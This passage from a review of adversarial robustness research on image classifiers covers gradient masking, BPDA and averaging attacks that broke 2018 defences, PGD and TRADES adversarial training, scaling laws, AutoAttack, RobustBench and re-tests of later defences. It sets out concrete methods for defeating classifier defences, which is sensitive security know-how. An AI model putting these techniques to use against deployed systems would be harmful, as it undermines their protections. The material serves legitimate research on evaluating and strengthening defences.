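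| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Changed the picture's size and position at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Moved the picture towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Swapped the picture for the closest one that a generator could make | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | Trained on freshly attacked pictures | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Trained partly on pictures attacked through an earlier network | 15% |

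Most of these figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Cascade adversarial training was tested at half that budget, and the input transformations and Defense-GAN were tested under ℓ2 limits. The figure for local intrinsic dimensionality is a little doubtful, because the study's appendix gives 2% at half the budget, and robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The method's designers had proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

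The last two rows show the defences that didn't mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what their designers had claimed. Some of the other designers had also combined their method with adversarial training. Under attack, thermometer encoding combined this way kept 30% accuracy, compared with the 80% its designers had reported, and did worse than adversarial training alone. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no improvement.

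### How to recover a useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. They divide it into three kinds and give attackers a different technique for overcoming each.

Shattered gradients come from steps with no usable slope. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the digits unchanged and occasionally flips one, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. JPEG compression and rounding have the same effect.

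A defence might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope at 100 is zero. But an attacker who can change each value by up to eight can raise 100 to 108, which rounds to 112. The gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, whereas the attacker can make a much larger one, and over that distance the rounded value rises roughly as fast as the original. The attacker therefore runs the picture through the real rounding to get the network's answer, but treats the rounding as a straight line of slope 1 when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding and f is the rest of the network, the attacker uses the gradient of f at the point g(x) in place of the gradient of f(g(x)). Each change to the picture is slightly wrong, but over many changes the errors matter less and the picture moves in the right direction.

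The researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation. It works for any hard-to-differentiate step that has a smooth stand-in. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp. The stand-in must be used only in the backward pass. When they also used it to compute the network's answer, the attack became far weaker or failed entirely, presumably because it then targeted a different network from the one being defended. Used correctly, and with averaging for the transformations that were also random, the method cut accuracy under the strongest input-transformation defences from over 60% to zero.

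Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers for each picture. A gradient computed from one draw mixes a part that all draws share with a part peculiar to that draw, and an attacker who follows it ends up fooling a version of the network that won't occur again. Averaging over several draws preserves the shared part and shrinks the rest, by a factor of about three for ten draws. The mathematics is simple, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

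∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation and E is the average over all its possible values. Ten draws per step were enough to bring stochastic activation pruning down to zero. Its designers had tested it only with a single step along a single draw's gradient.

The designers of random resizing and padding had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". The defence allows 12,528 patterns, each a combination of size and position, but an attacker can sample from them instead of trying them all. Athalye and colleagues sampled fresh patterns throughout their attack and cut the accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

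Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process a picture over many rounds, because each round multiplies the gradient by some factor. If each factor is a half, 100 rounds shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each is two, they enlarge it by as much. PixelDefend is one such defence, and its designers thought it impractical to attack through the whole process. Athalye and colleagues again computed the gradient as if the process left the picture unchanged, and their attack cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

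Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generator, a network that produces digit-like images, can make. The defence should leave the generator's own pictures unchanged, so an attacker can search among those for one that fools the network. This search needs a gradient through the generator only once. It succeeded every time, with changes 1.46 times as large as on an undefended network. But the real defence finds the nearest picture only approximately, and its errors stopped the altered digits from fooling the network. The protection therefore came from these errors, not from the principle behind the defence. The attack that did work on the real version succeeded on only 45% of digits, which accounts for the 55% in the table.

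Masking can also arise unintentionally. Training on one-step attacks, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014, can leave the loss sharply curved close to each picture. Plots in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) show this curvature, which points a one-step attack in a harmless direction even though the network still misclassifies other nearby pictures. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a similar pattern in networks with masked gradients, where the loss rises sharply along the gradient and soon falls, whereas in an undefended network it rises and stays high. Masking probably explains why the 2014 network made more mistakes on digits altered to fool a different network than on digits altered using its own gradients.

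### Testing by someone who knows the defence

Some of the designers' own results suggested that their attacks were not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of this. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, an attacker without access to the network may beat one with full access, or random guessing may find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the picture may also fail to clearly help the attacker, or an attacker with no limit may sometimes fail. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack, which had full access to the network, but only 67% against adversarial pictures made for another network. The strongest version of Defense-GAN had withstood an attack with no limit on the change more than 95% of the time, although such an attacker could in principle replace a 3 with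 a 7.

The studies of 2016 to 2018 were hard to dismiss because they broke each defence within the limits its designers had set on the attacker's budget and access. The remaining objection was that the attacks took longer, but Athalye and colleagues argued that a network does not become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their paper won a best-paper award at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, according to a blog review with the same title, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). Gradient masking remained a problem, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective before someone breaks it.

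The accepted standard of evidence did change. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues could count it in their defence's favour that they saw no way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of it. After 2018, designers were expected to search for such a way themselves. Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack, which is built against a specific defence only after that defence is complete, and for a new one whenever the designer changes the defence.

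Researchers could test their own defence in good faith and still get a misleading result. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector was tested against an attack its designers had built for it, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack's search was getting stuck. They ignored the detector and made pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal.

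## 2017 to 2026: adversarial training and its slowing gains

Adversarial training with PGD survived the 2018 re-test, which broke most rival defences, and no other defence has replaced it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) still calls it the most reliable defence known. The method's scores on CIFAR-10 rose quickly until 2020 and have risen slowly since.

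### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the pictures as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering it on the worst version of each picture that the attacker is allowed to make. Their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ is the network's weights and E is the average over all pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If training could bring this number close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the network, whichever attack produced it.

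Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program uses PGD to approximate it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD on every picture in the batch, with the weights fixed, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

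Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, though ten later became the norm. The program computes a new attack each time a picture comes up, because the weights have changed and the old attack may no longer work.

In step 3, the trainer can compute the gradient with the worst attacked picture held fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which picture is the worst. This follows from Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, because a small shift in δ can't raise the loss any further at the worst picture. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and deep networks satisfy neither assumption. Mądry and colleagues relied on it anyway, and the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

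They also checked whether PGD comes close to the true maximum. For several pictures, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for the method under AutoAttack, which came out three years later.

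Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD attacks ended up giving the same answer to every picture, although they could learn the task from ordinary digits. The attack used in training also mattered. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack of 2014 learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

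On MNIST, the best network kept 89.3% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 network's robustness "still far from satisfactory", but concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and expected further work in this direction to produce a robust one.

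### What it costs

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in one step of modern adversarial training, using as their unit a forward pass, which is one run of a picture through the network. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about two more units, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack step takes only two, because it needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights. Ten attack steps take 20, and the rest of the procedure adds seven, for a total of 27, about nine times as much as ordinary training.

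The obvious way to speed up adversarial training is to use one attack step instead of ten. Researchers have made this work with a random start and other adjustments, but it can fail suddenly. Pan trained a small network, ResNet-18, on one-step attacks and tested it regularly with ten-step PGD. During one pass through the training pictures, its accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, and most of the drop happened within 75 batches. The network still resisted the one-step attack, and its clean accuracy rose, so the training program gave no sign of a problem.

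Pan found that a running average of the recent weights usually stayed robust through the collapse if the training loss also kept the network's answers to clean and attacked pictures close together. Pan's remedy was to test the network after every pass and return to the averaged weights if robustness had dropped. This prevented collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the best result Pan knew of for a fast method. The method reduces the computation needed for adversarial training, but its score is far below the record.

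### TRADES

Many later networks use a different loss, called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors under attack into two groups: pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack, and pictures that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a wrong answer. TRADES has a separate term for each:

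loss(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for picture x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The label term, loss(x, y), rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The consistency term, multiplied by β, penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) presents the method with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D, a standard measure that is zero when the two lists match.

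For example, suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The label term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β at 6, the consistency term is 1.36, so training mainly pushes the two predictions closer together.

The attack also changes slightly, searching for the picture whose probabilities differ most from the original's instead of the one with the highest loss. The search can't start at the original picture, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there, so the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

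The value of β determines how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53% to 44.68%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6.0 points.

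With a larger network and β set to 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. A version of TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, in which attackers could see only the networks' answers. AutoAttack later lowered TRADES's accuracy from 56.61% to 53.08%.

### More pictures

The consistency term doesn't use the label, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out, and several groups tried it in 2019. The label term does need labels, but a network trained in the ordinary way can guess the missing ones, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

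Extra pictures help because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, and the network trains on them repeatedly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test pictures peaks soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then falls markedly as training continues. Researchers call this robust overfitting, because the network gets better at resisting attacks on the pictures it has seen but worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

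Training on extra pictures can raise robust accuracy. Two RobustBench entries from October 2020 come from the same paper and use the same design, WideResNet-70-16, which is 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with additional real pictures has 65.87%.

Since 2021, most record-setting networks have used synthetic pictures instead. These come from image generators, lately diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic pictures as extra data if the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. Such pictures help even though the generator had no new pictures to learn from, because it can produce millions of plausible variations, and a network that trains on each one only a few times can't easily memorise them.

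Wu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by changing only the mix of training images. Their vision transformer reached 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on the original images. When 90% of the training images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones, it reached 73.77%, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. The gain would probably be smaller for a WideResNet, because vision transformers are especially prone to overfitting.

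Using better synthetic images helps, as does using more of them. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million synthetic images scored 66.10%. In 2023, the same design scored 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator.

### The record scores

The table lists successive high scores on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All are for single networks without additions such as MeanSparse, whose higher AutoAttack score did not hold up under a stronger attack.

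| Published | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (ICLR) | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | real, unlabelled |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| 2023 (ICML) | 70.69% | 93.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
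| 2023 (BMVC) | 71.07% | 93.27% | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 (ICML) | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between June 2017, when Mądry and colleagues released their paper, and October 2020, or about 6.5 points a year. It rose another 7.8 points by the middle of 2024, or about 2 points a year. Clean accuracy also rose over these years. For a given network and set of training images, changing β raises one and lowers the other, but larger networks and more images improved both.

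RobustBench has had no new CIFAR-10 leader since 2024, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that its newest model of any kind also dates from 2024. But the leaderboard doesn't include every result. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in a more detailed table in the same paper) and 95.76% on clean images. This appears to be the highest published AutoAttack score for a single network with no randomness. The 76.63% reported for the randomised defence of 2026 was measured against a different attack, so the two figures aren't comparable.

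Wu and colleagues' vision transformer cuts the picture into small patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others. Earlier transformers trained this way on small pictures had done worse than WideResNets. Besides the synthetic pictures, the team needed a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. A smaller version of their network scored 75.06% on clean pictures with the usual optimiser and 94.35% with the new one. The final network improved on the 2024 record by only 1.3 points.

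People correctly identified roughly 90% of the same attacked pictures, about 16 points more than the 2024 leader. At 2 points a year, closing that gap would take until about 2032. It will probably take longer, because the recent gains depended on rapidly growing amounts of computation.

### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, also studied how much additional computation could help. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures from seven generator settings. They measured the quality of each setting's pictures by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. The FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

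They then fitted formulas to more than 200 training runs. The simplest that takes quality into account is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on test pictures, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The first fraction shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures. Better pictures lower both B and E.

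The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more pictures. With good pictures, both should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times as much computation, the network should be about nine times as large and there should be about eleven times as many pictures.

The team tested this advice on new networks. According to the formula, the 70.69% network of 2023 was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same total computation, scored 71.59%. The 73.71% record came from following the same advice with more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

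The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula gives an E of 0.48, and a more complicated version gives 0.52, both well above zero. When the team converted losses into accuracies, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%. Reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, on the order of a billion times the computation used to set the record. Running them would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time roughly 3,000 years.

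The exact number is not very reliable, because it extends a fitted curve to about a billion times the computation of the largest run. The curve also describes only WideResNets with one style of training. Wu and colleagues' transformer scored slightly higher than the 2024 record with a sixth as many distinct synthetic pictures, of slightly lower quality, so a different design can improve on the curve. But even if the true number were a million times smaller, the conclusion would stand, because nobody is going to use 10²⁴ operations to label tiny pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues also conclude that progress needs better algorithms and designs, not just more computation.

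### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

A plateau at 90% might come from a flaw in the formula or in the test, so the team ran its human study on the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record network. The three viewers labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. They then labelled the same pictures without the attack. Each viewer had done at least 21% worse on the attacked versions, so the attack had made the pictures harder for people too.

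The resulting estimate of 90.46% accuracy for people means that, to a typical viewer, nearly a tenth of the attacked test pictures no longer fit their labels. The team's count of 727 invalid pictures uses a stricter definition of invalid. For this count, it added OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 as a fourth labeller, which labelled 44% of the 2,629 pictures correctly. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

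In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Changes within the budget of 8/255 had effectively turned the object into a different one. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. In the rest of the invalid pictures, people couldn't clearly make out any object.

The invalid pictures explain little of the gap between the record network and people, which is about 17 points with or without them. Removing them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

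The match between the formula's plateau and the human score may be partly a coincidence, because the human score comes from attacks on one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones do. If that trend continues, attacks on even more robust networks would produce more invalid pictures, and the highest possible score would fall.

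### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 categories. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench at 8/255 is 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%. That result comes from the same 2023 paper that reported 70.69% on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-100 networks are about as robust as the best CIFAR-10 network was in 2018.

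On ImageNet, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255. They also tend to train with fewer attack steps, because the photographs are much larger. Reznik and colleagues used networks trained with only three steps, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (October 2022) used five steps and just ten passes through the training pictures. That paper reported a robust accuracy of 38.61%, which it described as a record. By 2024 the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's comparison was 62.12%, from a large transformer with MeanSparse added, and its clean accuracy was 78.80%. ImageNet scores have therefore risen faster than CIFAR-10 scores in recent years, but the best network still fails on more than a third of the attacked photographs, even at half the budget.

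### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare their clean accuracy with that of other robust networks. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* instead compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy. The "similar design" column compares each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

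| Test | Robust models | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to a similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model, ten most robust only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

The comparison with a similar design better measures how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the gap to the best ordinary model also reflects the older or smaller designs that robust networks often use. About half of the matches are approximate because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact design. Using only exact matches shrinks the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points and changes the others by about half a point or less.

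Someone choosing a model for a product might care more about how a robust network compares with the best ordinary one on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the leader on RobustBench gets 6.32% wrong. The gap is less than six percentage points, but the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many errors.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. The average clean accuracy of newly published robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.54% to 91.00%. On CIFAR-10, combining a robust network with an ordinary one can narrow the gap further. MixedNUTS, which took this approach in 2024, reaches 95.19% on clean pictures, within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four points below the leader's.

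## 2019 to 2026: stricter tests and the defences that still failed them

Before 2020, robustness scores from different papers were hard to compare, because each team chose its own attack and ran it on its own defence. A weak attack made the defence look strong, as re-tests from 2016 to 2018 had repeatedly shown. Researchers responded with written guidelines, a standard attack and a public leaderboard. These made real progress much easier to recognise, but leading conferences kept accepting defences that other researchers soon broke.

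### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues released *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, in February 2019. Its nine authors included both attackers and designers of defences. Carlini and Athalye had broken many defences, Papernot had helped to invent defensive distillation, and Mądry had helped to develop adversarial training with PGD.

Their main advice is that designers who have finished a defence should try as hard as they can to break it. They warn that attacks often fail only because someone applied them incorrectly. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a broken attack and a working defence both produce high accuracy.

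The guide's checklist includes several ways to catch a broken attack. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack succeed more often, the attack was stopping too early. If the attacker may change the picture as much as they like, the model's accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. The attack should also work on a defence that others have already broken.

Designers should also combine attacks picture by picture. Suppose two attacks each leave 50% accuracy. If they fool the same pictures, the defence's accuracy is 50%, but if they fool opposite halves of the test set, it is zero. Reporting only the better attack's average would give 50% in both cases.

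The guide also asks designers to release their code and trained networks. In their 2018 re-test, Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues made the checklist's first item a warning against following it mindlessly. They point out that a useless defence could pass every check, while adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences known, doesn't pass them all.

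### AutoAttack

A year later, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reported that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that worked without tuning for each new defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

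One of the four is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step, and a poorly chosen one can leave the attack stuck well below the highest loss. Auto-PGD begins with steps twice as long as the budget, so it can cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best picture so far.

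Another part of AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with a different loss. The usual loss gives no useful gradient when a network's logits are very large, which is how defensive distillation had stopped attacks. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of logits:

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct category's logit, z_other is the largest of the rest, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all. With logits of 5, 2 and 0, the first being correct, the loss is −3/5, or −0.6. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss is still −0.6, so the attack can't lose its way for that reason. The loss becomes positive once the answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this formula, which tries nine wrong categories in turn.

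The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

Testing with a variety of attacks matters because a defence can stop one attack and fail against another. The gradients of one CIFAR-10 network almost vanished under the usual loss. The network was 81.30% accurate on unaltered images and 79.67% accurate under the first version of Auto-PGD, but only 41.16% under the second.

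Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without randomness, mostly from recent conference papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, and for the other it came within 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
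|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2017) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% |

The reported figures ranked the defences in the wrong order, which would have misled a researcher choosing which idea to develop in 2019. Adversarial interpolation had the highest reported accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network in the test at this budget, but it turned out to be less robust than the 2017 method it was meant to improve on.

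AutoAttack also reduced accuracy below the reported figure in all nine of its tests on randomised defences, by more than ten percentage points in seven. Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Thirteen defences with their own adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these tests were good enough. They picked thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and got past all of them, using only known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply.

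One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, for example the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and its slope at a given point is useless to an attacker. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training.

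Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating, at each step, the average slope around the picture from 20,000 randomly shifted copies, and followed that slope instead. After 100 steps the network's accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives a network of this design more than 40%, so adding the defence had made the network less robust.

Another defence combined many small classifiers using the idea behind error-correcting codes, which can recover a message even when some of its digits are wrong. Each classifier gave a yes-or-no output for the picture, and the system chose the category whose expected outputs matched best. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at the standard budget and nearly 40% at a budget of half the brightness range, and they took the steady decline between the two as evidence against gradient masking.

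The 40% figure is impossible because an attacker who can change every pixel's value by half the range can turn any picture into the same plain grey square. The classifier can give that square only one answer, which is right for 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The designers' attack must have missed adversarial examples.

The cause was code that applied an exponential function and then took logarithms. These steps should nearly cancel out, but they produced rounding errors that ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed them and attacked the logits directly, which cut accuracy at the standard budget to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong categories from five random starting points brought accuracy below 5%.

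The ensemble diversity defence had a more ordinary problem, weak testing. Its designers trained several networks to disagree about the wrong categories, so that one change would be less likely to fool them all, and reported 48.4% accuracy at a small budget of 0.01. They had used many attacks, but several were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly altered picture and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

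One of the thirteen defences, which Tramèr and colleagues had expected to survive, gave each category its own adversarially trained detector and accepted the classifier's answer only if the detector for that category agreed. The designers had tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong category's detector was already highest. But that attack could raise the dog detector's score while the classifier labelled the picture "ship", in which case the defence would still reject it. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong category at a time and altered the picture to fool both the classifier and that category's detector. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary pictures.

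AutoAttack alone would not have found all these failures. Croce and Hein had tested four of the same thirteen defences with it, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could fully test a defence, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

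### What RobustBench admits

Croce, Hein and others launched RobustBench in October 2020, with AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep the scores meaningful, RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. A network must have gradients that are generally not zero, must give the same output for the same picture every time, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules would exclude many of the defences that failed in 2018, including thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. They also exclude some defences that might work, because AutoAttack's standard version can't measure them reliably.

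The leaderboard gives each network two scores, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. It held more than 120 networks by late 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The two scores are usually equal or nearly so. The clearest exceptions near the top are three networks that add a new component to an existing robust one:

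| Component and original network | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 BMVC network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on the March 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's inner signals. The neural ODE block passes those signals through a differential equation designed to bring slightly different pictures to the same stable point. Both defences seem to improve the original network under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack all three defended networks score below the originals.

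The stronger attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, the attacker replaced the new operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018. For the neural ODE, the attacker only had to add pictures altered to fool the original network. So even on a leaderboard with a standard test, a new component can gain several points by making the test less effective.

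RobustBench marks a score as potentially unreliable when AutoAttack's results look suspicious, as it does for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack left it at 32.34%, a classic sign of gradient masking. The current lowest accuracy for that network is 7.40%. RobustBench does not mark the MeanSparse entries, although their AutoAttack scores are also too high.

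### Purifying pictures with diffusion models

RobustBench's rules exclude diffusion purification, one of the most prominent recent alternatives to adversarial training. This defence adds random noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural picture for an ordinary classifier to label. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used a similar idea in 2018, with weaker generators.

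An attacker has to pass the gradient through every denoising step, and the noise is different each time a picture is purified. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of testing methods, that early evaluations used faulty gradients and purified each attacked picture only once. Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, and the defence's robustness collapsed. A separate re-test called DiffHammer confirmed the result.

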